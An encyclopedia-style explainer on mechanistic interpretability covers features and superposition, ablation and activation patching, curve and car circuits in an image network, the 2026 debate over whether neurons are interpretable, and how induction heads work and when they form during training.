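# Circuits and abrupt changes during training in the study of how neural networks work

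## From single neurons to circuits and training histories

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computation inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training data, so engineers choose how a network learns without choosing what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares explaining a network to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

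In much early work, researchers studied neurons one at a time to find which inputs activated them. Around 2020, a group at OpenAI began studying the connections between neurons, and by 2022 researchers at Anthropic were tracking how connected groups of components form during training.

### Neurons, features and superposition

A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the total. The output is the neuron's activation. A common choice of function is the ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activity in an earlier neuron raises a later neuron's activation if the weight connecting them is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative.

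To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run many inputs through the network and collect those that activate the neuron most. They can reasonably say that a neuron represents blue if it is active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if forcing its activation up or down moves the output towards or away from blue things. The same approach works for any single component, or "unit", examined alone.

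Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers disagree about how many have a clear meaning. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether it was responding to some subtle shape common to all three, they generated images that activate it strongly. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common shape. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make connections hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

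One response is to treat the feature, rather than the neuron, as the natural unit of meaning. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of neurons. For example, if two neurons have activations 3 and 4 and a feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), the strength of the feature is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A feature carried by one neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along that neuron's axis.

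A network can store more features than it has neurons by representing features as directions, and the hypothesis that networks do this is called superposition. Two neurons define a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three features can share it if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two false readings to zero. When the first two are both present at strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. The arrangement therefore works when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at once, and the network can tolerate some interference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) singles out these two conditions. Larger spaces have room for far more features because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number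 of dimensions n, even though only n directions can be exactly perpendicular.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but such neurons do not prove it. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024), who showed that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons to give every feature its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), the main source of the idea in its present form, studied very small networks. According to the paper, superposition probably also occurs in real models, but the geometry and learning dynamics seen in the small networks are much less certain to carry over.

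### How a transformer completes a sentence

Most current language models are transformers. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a trained model should complete with "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each of these four words is one token. For each token the model looks up a learned vector, and that vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a block of neurons known as an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and its effect is a plain addition:

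new vector = old vector + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added to it. Each component's contribution is a separate term in this sum, which makes the model easier to analyze.

The model predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, "in", but the landmark's name is two positions earlier. Attention heads move information between positions. Each head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from the residual stream at every position. It compares the query at "in" with the key of each token so far by multiplying their corresponding entries and summing the products. If the scores for the four tokens are 1, 4, 1 and 1, the softmax function converts them into proportions of about 0.04, 0.87, 0.04 and 0.04. The head mixes the four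 values in those proportions, multiplies the result by an output matrix, and adds it to the residual stream at "in". Elhage and colleagues stress that a head performs two separable operations. Queries and keys determine which token the information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies from it.

The MLP processes each position separately. Its neurons are the ordinary kind described above, and they often supply stored facts, such as where a famous building stands. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at "in" into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. If "Rome" has a logit 4 higher than "Paris", the model gives it about 55 times the probability, since e⁴ is roughly 55.

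### Why a list of units is not enough

Suppose unit A has activation 1 when a sentence contains a negation and 0 otherwise, unit B does the same for praise, and both feed a third unit, C. If C computes ReLU(A + B − 1), it is active only when negation and praise occur together. If it computes ReLU(A + B), it is active when the sentence contains negation or praise. If it computes ReLU(B − A), it is active for praise without negation. A and B have the same descriptions in all three networks, but the networks do different things.

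Adding C to the list would establish which inputs activate C, but not whether C gets its signal from A and B or by some other route. These two explanations could imply different results on inputs nobody has tried, and deciding between them requires looking at the connections. A circuit is a subgraph of a network's computation, made of components (or features) and the connections between them, that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behaviour.

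Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested the unit-by-unit approach on a machine that engineers fully understand. They took a simulation of the chip in an early Atari console, with 3,510 transistors, and disabled transistors one at a time to see whether three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the rest stopped only one game when disabled. These transistors implement simple operations such as addition, which that game happened to need in a way the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call one that stopped only Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

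Their result also raises doubts about circuit research, because they had the chip's complete wiring diagram and the methods they applied to it did not reveal how the chip computes. But a wiring diagram shows only which parts connect. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) point out that researchers can also read the sign and strength of every connection in a neural network, which neuroscientists usually cannot do in a brain. Even so, a weight means little until researchers know what the units at its two ends represent, just as an instruction in a compiled program means little until someone has worked out what its variables hold. Circuit research therefore depends on the study of individual units and adds to it.

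Jonas and Kording suggested that their experiment would have been more informative if they could have isolated a single function of the chip. Circuit researchers generally try to isolate a single function of a model. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the usual procedure. Researchers choose a narrow behaviour that the model performs well, decide what will count as a component, and intervene on components and connections to find the important ones. They then work out what each one does and test the whole circuit. They repeat the middle steps until the proposed circuit stops changing.

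### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means removing its contribution to see what changes. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces the activation with its average over many inputs, and resampled ablation replaces it with its value on some other input. Activation patching is a more deliberate version of resampling. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, saves an activation, and copies it into a run on a second prompt chosen to differ in one respect.

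A made-up circuit shows how the result can depend on the choice of intervention. Two heads, A and B, have activation 1 on "The Colosseum is in" and 0 on "The building is in", and both feed a neuron C. The logit for "Rome" exceeds the logit for "Paris" by 4 × C. In one version, C requires both heads, so C = ReLU(A + B − 1). In the other, either head is enough, and C is 1 whenever A + B is at least 1. The table gives the logit difference after each intervention.

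| Intervention | C needs both heads | C needs either head |
|---|---|---|
| Colosseum prompt, no change | 4 | 4 |
| Building prompt, no change | 0 | 0 |
| Colosseum prompt, A set to zero or copied from the building run | 0 | 4 |
| Colosseum prompt, A set to its mean of 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Colosseum prompt, A and B both copied from the building run | 0 | 0 |
| Building prompt, A copied from the Colosseum run | 0 | 4 |
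| Building prompt, A and B both copied from the Colosseum run | 4 | 4 |

A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if restoring it brings the behaviour back. When a behaviour needs two heads together, each is necessary but not sufficient. If either head is enough on its own, each is sufficient but not necessary, and a researcher who only ablated them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend running the experiment in both directions. Noising copies activations from the altered prompt's run into the original run to test necessity, while denoising copies them the other way to test sufficiency.

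The 2 in the fourth row illustrates an objection to mean ablation. Head A is always at 0 or 1 in this example, so setting it to 0.5 puts the network in a state it never reaches on its own. Setting a head to zero can cause the same problem in a real model, where zero may not be an ordinary value. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that Chan and colleagues (2022) preferred resampled values for this reason, though well-known studies have used zeros and means.

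The right-hand column matters in practice because networks can have backup components. Some attention heads do little in normal operation but take over when another head fails. McGrath and colleagues (2023), cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, found that such backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, so ablating the original head shows only about 30% of its effect.

Researchers studying image networks had already found problems with ablating single neurons. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) describes experiments in which a neuron's selectivity for one image class, such as a breed of dog, barely predicted how much overall accuracy fell when the experimenters silenced it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argues that overall accuracy was the wrong measure because selective units were crucial for recognising particular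 classes. In the data from the first experiments, selectivity was only weakly correlated with the loss of accuracy on particular classes, at about 0.22 in magnitude. Some highly selective neurons mattered a great deal to one class, but many did not matter.

To test a whole circuit, researchers use a stricter experiment in which they ablate everything outside the proposed circuit and measure its faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the full model's behaviour. *Retrieval and competition* (2026) did this in a model of proteins, setting every component outside the proposed circuit to zero. To test a single connection, researchers use path patching, which copies an activation along one route without changing its other effects. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in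 the behaviour.

All of these results also depend on which prompts are compared. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the parts of a model that process the landmark, while copying from an Italian version of the sentence locates the parts that process language. A component that responds the same way to both prompts in a comparison will not show up, even if the model depends on it heavily.

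### Loss, checkpoints and phase changes

Training reduces a number called the loss. For a language model, the loss on one token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, measured in nats. The loss is 0.69 nats for a probability of one half, 2.3 for one in ten and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Each training step computes the average loss on a batch of examples and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. A long run has many thousands of steps, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a complete network, so researchers can repeat any of the experiments above on it.

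Repeating an ablation at different points in training can give different results. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that ablating class-selective neurons reduced an image network's accuracy more in the early passes through the training data than in later ones. Someone who studied only the finished network would underestimate what these neurons once did. Saphra (2023), whose argument Barez and colleagues take up, argues that studying only the final checkpoint risks misjudging both the function and the origin of what is there. Ablation at the end of training can show that a component is necessary at that point, but not that the behaviour first appeared because the component formed.

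Some of what happens between checkpoints is abrupt, and researchers call such a shift a phase change or phase transition. The name comes from physics, where water cools steadily and then freezes at a particular temperature. In the study of neural networks it is an analogy. It means that something changed quickly relative to the rest of training, and it does not commit anyone to a strict discontinuity or to the physical theory of freezing. The "something" can be any of three things:

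- the loss, when its curve drops or bends sharply;
- a behaviour, when the network's score on some task jumps;
- the internal structure, when a component takes on a new role or a circuit forms within a short stretch of training.

An abrupt change in a network's performance can coincide with the formation of a circuit. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, saw a bump in the training loss when models became much better at using earlier text in the prompt and a type of attention head that copies repeated patterns appeared. In grokking, by contrast, a network starts to do well on new examples long after it has fitted its training data, although the responsible circuit has been growing gradually in the meantime.

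Average loss is a particularly poor guide to the other two. Suppose a model suddenly acquires a skill that matters for one token in a thousand, and its loss on those tokens falls from 5 nats to 1. The average falls by only 0.004 nats, too little to notice on an ordinary chart. Michaud and colleagues (2023) proposed that the smooth loss curves of large models may be the sum of many such small jumps. An all-or-nothing score can mislead in the opposite way, by jumping while the underlying probabilities improve steadily.

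Following a mechanism through training takes much more work than studying it only in the finished network, and may not always be worthwhile. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence of internal changes preceding changes in behaviour is retrospective, because researchers identified the mechanism in the finished model and then looked for it in earlier checkpoints. Tracing connections also takes a lot of work, and the resulting circuits are usually incomplete. For any network studied in these ways, it is therefore worth asking what tracing the connections added to knowing the units, and what watching the mechanism form added to studying the finished network.

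## Curve and car detectors in an image network

Circuit analysis in its present form began with InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, including many breeds of dog. In March 2020 Olah and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* that they could follow parts of its computation by reading the weights between its neurons. They made three general claims about neural networks:

- Features are the fundamental units. They correspond to directions, which sometimes line up with single neurons, and researchers can rigorously study and understand them.
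- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study and understand.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks and on different tasks, a claim known as universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" calls its three claims speculative and models them on Theodor Schwann's three claims about cells from 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong. The paper's own third claim, that similar features and circuits recur across networks, had the weakest support. Curve detectors and one other simple kind of detector had been seen in four image networks, evidence the paper describes as anecdotal. This evidence also concerned only features. Showing that circuits recur would require finding the same pattern of weights between matching features in several networks.

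### How the network detects a curve

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which means it applies each neuron at every position in the image. The connection between two neurons in successive layers is therefore a small grid of weights, often five by five, with one weight for each relative position. If the top-left weight is positive, the earlier neuron's activity above and to the left of a position raises the later neuron's activation at that position.

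One early layer contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different orientation. Olah and colleagues first examined these neurons individually. Both the images generated to activate the neurons and the photographs that activated them most contained curves. The neurons responded to artificial curves near their own orientation but only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's activation fell while the next one's rose, and together the family covered all orientations.

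Each curve detector gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. In the grid of weights that connects it to the simpler curve detector of the same orientation, the strong positive weights form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later detector therefore adds up evidence that a suitably angled piece of curve is present at each point along the arc. Simpler detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same arc.

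In a simplified version, the matching detector has a weight of 1 at five points along the arc, and the opposite detector has a weight of −1 at the same points. A complete curve activates the matching detector at all five points, for a total of 5, while a fragment covering two points gives 2. Pieces of curve facing the wrong way give a negative total, which the ReLU turns into zero.

The real weights have finer structure. A simpler detector whose orientation differs slightly from the curve detector's often has larger weights on the side of the arc that it fits better. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation from one curve detector to the next.

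To test this account, the researchers set every weight by hand according to the algorithm they had inferred, without copying the trained values. Olah and colleagues report that the handmade neurons "significantly mimic" the originals, and Cammarata and colleagues later described the work in a separate article, *Curve Circuits* (2021). The inferred algorithm is therefore enough to produce much of the behaviour, but many smaller weights into the trained network's curve detectors remained unexplained.

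### What the weights added

The images that activate a neuron most strongly may not reveal rarer or weaker causes of its activation. Its incoming weights show every way the previous layer can activate it. Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second cause in the curve detectors' weights, although the small weights that remain unexplained might reflect one.

Weights can also distinguish between mechanisms that favour the same images. A neuron deeper in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads whichever way they face. Its weights support the explanation that the network recognises left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then combines the results, rather than the alternative that the neuron responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other, run through three layers, and later neurons take input from both. Some connections bypass the two pathways,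 so the separation is incomplete.

The car detector in mixed4c, a middle-to-late layer, has positive weights from window detectors towards the top of the grid and from wheel detectors towards the bottom, so it responds to windows above wheels. The photographs that activate it most strongly could hardly have shown that this arrangement matters, because nearly every photograph of a car has the windows above the wheels.

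### The car feature among the dog neurons

In the original example of superposition, the car neuron fed into a number of neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs. Olah and colleagues had expected that layer to contain another dedicated car detector. They interpreted the result as the network storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, which would save neurons for more important tasks.

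Such storage is useful only if later neurons can distinguish the cars from the dogs. Suppose one kind of dog activates neuron D1, another kind activates D2, and a car activates both, always at strength 1. A later neuron that computes ReLU(D1 + D2 − 1) is active for the car and outputs 0 for either dog alone. Another that computes ReLU(D1 − D2) is active for the first kind of dog and outputs 0 for the car. The scheme fails if both kinds of dog appear together, because the neuron computing ReLU(D1 + D2 − 1) is then active even though there is no car.

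If networks do this widely, individual neurons are poor building blocks for circuits. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used a sparse autoencoder to extract more interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first one's activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers later drew circuits between similar learned features, including in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

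The image network was only part of the reason for this change. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other reasons: representations seemed to change from layer to layer, and language models seemed to spread facts over many neurons.

### Cammarata's reversal

Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at the AI company Goodfire, withdrew the superposition interpretation in October 2026. He and Olah had found the car circuit in 2019, and he writes in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that it was the only example of its kind he ever saw. He reports that nothing later in the network uses the combination of dog neurons to detect a car. In the simplified example, this would mean that no neuron computes anything like ReLU(D1 + D2 − 1). The connections from the car neuron would still exist, but they would not store a car feature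 for later use. Cammarata attributes them to ordinary generalisation and composition, and knows of no other published circuit with the structure that superposition requires.

He offers another explanation for the many neurons in InceptionV1 that seemed to have no clear meaning. He thinks flaws in the architecture overloaded the later layers, and weak tools made the result look worse than it was. He trained a version with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and found 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, whereas he and his colleagues had found almost none in the original. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had neurons for particular cars.

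This is good evidence that an image network of this size need not have illegible neurons. By itself, it does not explain the illegible neurons in the original network, because the improved network is a different one. Cammarata therefore also retrained the original architecture and tracked its least legible neurons as they developed. He found that they expanded from one concept into related ones, a process he calls recursive generalisation. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might mistake its inputs for an arbitrary mixture.

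For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and he counts each sign, or pole, separately. He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, and about 7 per cent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand another 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

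Better tools and newer models may explain much of the difference, but the two figures measure different things. A neuron with unrelated jobs at its two poles would count as two poles with one job each. Cammarata acknowledges that the result also depends on how far the audit extends into weak activations and on what counts as one job. He describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines.

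In November, his colleagues published more detailed measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its blocks of neurons for each token. When they removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in these blocks, the model's loss rose by 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. From the description alone, a second model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with the second model's token-by-token predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron. Their claims are more cautious than the title of Cammarata's essay, and they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

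### The sceptics

In October 2026, MIT Technology Review gathered several critical responses to the essay, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but thought it did not significantly change the overall picture of interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field.

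Hilton's objection could hold even if every figure in the audit is right, because a complete list of what each neuron responds to would not show how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

Accounts also conflict directly over the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to the magazine, Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Olah and colleagues had ruled out a common shape based on their generated images, but the cat and car parts in those images could themselves contain the V. Artificial V shapes with no fur or metal would be a better test, like the artificial curves the researchers used to test the curve detectors.

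### Which parts a circuit should connect

If Cammarata is right, researchers can draw circuits between neurons and use the network's own weights as the connections, as Olah and colleagues did for curves. Some researchers had begun doing so in language models before his essay appeared. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons gave as sparse a description as sparse autoencoder features, and developed a method for tracing circuits between neurons.

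If superposition is common, researchers have to separate the features before they can interpret the connections. A sparse autoencoder can do this, but it only approximates the network's activations, so a circuit drawn between its features may contain errors that come from the autoencoder.

The choice also depends on whether researchers define a neuron by what activates it or by what it does. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. When Shone and Dunlap judged neurons by their outputs, they found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A circuit diagram could treat the "John" neuron as a part with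 one effect, even though the inputs that activate it most would make it look polysemantic.

Circuits made of legible neurons could still be very large. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep active per token to limit the increase in loss to 2.9 per cent, the figure Tigges and colleagues reported. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons grew about twentyfold. The test measures how many neurons matter, not whether each has a clear meaning. Even if they all do, a complete neuron-level account of a single prediction has many more parts in a large model than in a small one.

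## Induction heads and the training window in which they form

Many circuits in language models depend on one attention head changing where another attends. The best-known example is a pair of heads that continues repeated text. Given the tokens A B C A B, the pair raises the probability of C. Elhage and colleagues worked out the mechanism in 2021 from the weights of a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. The next year, Olsson and colleagues followed such heads through training and argued that this mechanism might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in predictions that comes from earlier text in the prompt.

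### The two matrices of an attention head

The two operations of a head, choosing where to attend and what to copy, each use a pair of learned matrices: W_Q and W_K for queries and keys, and W_V and W_O for values and output. If x_i is the residual stream at position i, the score for attending from position i to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

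The ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so that the product is a single number. Softmax converts the scores into proportions a_ij, and the head then adds this to the residual stream at position i:

Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j, where W_OV = W_O W_V

In the first layer, x is the vector for a token, so researchers can convert each of the query-key matrix W_QK and the output-value matrix W_OV into a table with one entry for every pair of tokens. The first table gives the attention score between two tokens, and the second gives how much attending to one token changes the logit of another. Elhage and colleagues call these tables the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

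### Following A B C A B through two layers

The first layer of the circuit contains a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it, whatever the tokens are. Let e(t) be the vector for token t, and let P be this head's output-value matrix. After the first layer, ignoring the other heads, the residual stream at position j is

x_j = e(t_j) + P e(t_{j−1})

Each position now holds its own token and, in a different set of directions, a copy of the token before it. A head in the second layer, with query-key matrix W, computes its scores from these sums. Multiplying them out gives four terms:

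score(i, j) = e(t_i)ᵀ W e(t_j) + e(t_i)ᵀ W P e(t_{j−1}) + [P e(t_{i−1})]ᵀ W e(t_j) + [P e(t_{i−1})]ᵀ W P e(t_{j−1})

The second term compares the current token with the token before position j. If the product WP gives a high number when they match and a low one otherwise, the head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A head that does this and copies the token it attends to is an induction head.

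The table follows the example, assuming that a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Copied in by the previous-token head | none | A | B | C | A |
| Score from position 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of attention | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.97 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

Position 5 holds B, and position 3 is the only place where the copied token is also B. The induction head therefore puts 97 per cent of its attention on position 3, which holds C. If the head's output-value matrix adds 10 to the logit of any token that gets its full attention, the logit for C rises by 9.7 and those for A and B by about 0.13 each.

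Elhage and colleagues say that two attention heads compose when the later head uses the earlier head's output. The induction circuit uses K-composition, in which the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. In Q-composition it changes the queries, and in V-composition it changes the values that the later head copies. They first reported that K-composition with one previous-token head was the only significant composition in their two-layer model, but they later found a software error in that analysis. The corrected analysis showed that the previous-token head was as important as before, but that two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

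The mechanism does not depend on which tokens follow each other in ordinary language, so it should also work on random tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a random sequence repeated three times, and the induction heads attended to the predicted positions.

Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reports a more quantitative test on similar models. His group replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending exactly one token back recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token of the text recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing for matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75 per cent. The simple account therefore leaves about a quarter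 of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a very small model.

Other models can produce the same behaviour in another way. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of an earlier head that finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position. A later head then attends to the next position. This mechanism uses Q-composition and requires position information in the residual stream, which the models in their own study did not have.

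### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer model, no earlier head has added anything to the token vectors, so only the first of the four terms exists. The score depends on the current token and the attended token, but not on what came before the attended token. An induction head would predict C after B C A D B and D after B D A C B, because those are the tokens that followed the earlier B. Both sequences contain the same tokens and end in B, so a head that scores tokens only by their identity produces the same output for both.

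Heads can also favour particular distances. A head that always attended three tokens back would get both examples right, but it would fail if the earlier B were at a different distance. A one-layer model could use a separate head for every distance, but it would need more heads for longer texts.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. A one-layer model with h heads, vectors of dimension m and p bits of precision can solve the task only if h × m × p grows at least in proportion to the length of the input. Their proof uses a sequence of k slots, each followed by a 0 or a 1. One slot contains a question mark, and the sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct output is the digit after the marked slot.

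A one-layer head reduces the k digits to a weighted average and a total weight, neither of which depends on where the question mark is. The model must be able to recover any of the k digits from these numbers, so they must carry at least k bits, but all the heads together can carry only about h × m × p bits. The proof allows any function after the attention heads, so adding an MLP would not help.

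With two layers, the number of heads and the dimension can stay fixed as the sequence gets longer, and the precision needs to grow only with the logarithm of the sequence length. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that one head in each layer is enough, with no MLPs. The first head needs only position and the second only content, as in the circuit above. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

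One-layer models learn a cruder kind of copying. In the one Elhage and colleagues analysed, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the probability of tokens they attended to, in places where those tokens were generally plausible. Such heads make characteristic mistakes. A head that uses an earlier "keep" to promote both "in mind" and "at bay" must also promote "in bay" and "at mind", because its output depends only on the token it attends to.

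### What each head shows on its own

The previous-token head behaves the same way on all text, and its attention pattern is unrelated to repetition. Elhage and colleagues warn that anyone who overlooked its effect on the later head's keys would "totally misunderstand" its role. The head need not affect the output directly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to a small transformer's output, while leaving the second layer's attention and values unchanged, reduced accuracy only from 99.99 to 99.98 per cent.

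The induction head seems easier to interpret because it often attends to an earlier copy of the token that comes next, but its attention pattern does not show how it located that copy. If the previous-token head attended two tokens back instead of one, the induction head, with the same weights, would attend to position 4 in the example and predict A.

### The change during training

Reading the circuit from the weights is much harder in models with many layers and MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences. An induction head attends to tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the logits of the tokens it attends to (copying).

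An induction head must both match prefixes and raise the logit of the token it finds. In models with more than 16 layers, researchers found a few heads that match prefixes but lower that logit. When *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) tried to identify the training examples that promote induction heads, a measure based only on prefix matching did worse than one that used the whole head.

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at many points in training. These included small models with one to six layers, with and without MLPs, and six larger ones with up to 13 billion parameters. For each model they computed an in-context learning score:

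in-context learning score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token

The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts, so it is negative when the model predicts the later token better. A score of −0.4 means that the loss is 0.4 nats lower at the 500th token. The model therefore gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability there (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5), taking a geometric average.

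In models with at least two layers, the gain from context was under 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. Predictions had largely stopped improving after the first 50 tokens of a text, but after this change they continued to improve beyond that point. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump, a short stretch in which the loss fell more steeply than just before or after. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never gained much from context.

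The researchers looked for an outside cause and found no scheduled change in the training settings that matched the window. They report that the window in the small models ran from about 1 to 3 billion tokens, and that the learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion. That overlap is unlikely to explain the change, because the one-layer models had the same schedule but no bump. Small models trained only on books went through the same change.

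The position of the window depends on how the model is trained. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula to models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters. If B is the number of texts in a batch and C is their length in tokens, induction heads begin to form after about

e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38 tokens

Model size made no significant difference. For texts of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million training tokens with a batch size of 16 and about 410 million with a batch size of 512. Later experiments on smaller models addressed why the heads form so suddenly.

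Olsson and colleagues also examined how predictions of individual tokens in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* changed during the window. The last piece of the repeated name "Dursleys", "leys", became much easier to predict, while "Mrs Potter" became harder. Both earlier uses of "Mrs" are followed by "Dursley", so a model that continues repeated patterns would predict "Dursley" again. A general improvement in the model's knowledge of English would not explain why this prediction got worse just as the other got better. The researchers present the passage as an illustration, and one paragraph cannot establish how much of the overall gain comes from continuing repeated patterns.

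### Changing when induction heads can form

Induction heads and better in-context learning could appear together without one causing the other. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. The obstacle in a one-layer model is that the key at each position contains no information about the preceding token. Their "smeared key" models mix the two keys directly:

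new k_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1}

Here k_j is the ordinary key at position j. Each head learns its own number α, which the function σ converts into a proportion between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is 1, the head works as usual. When it is close to 0, the key at each position comes almost entirely from the previous token. In A B C A B, the key at C then represents B, and a query from the final B can match it without relying on an earlier layer.

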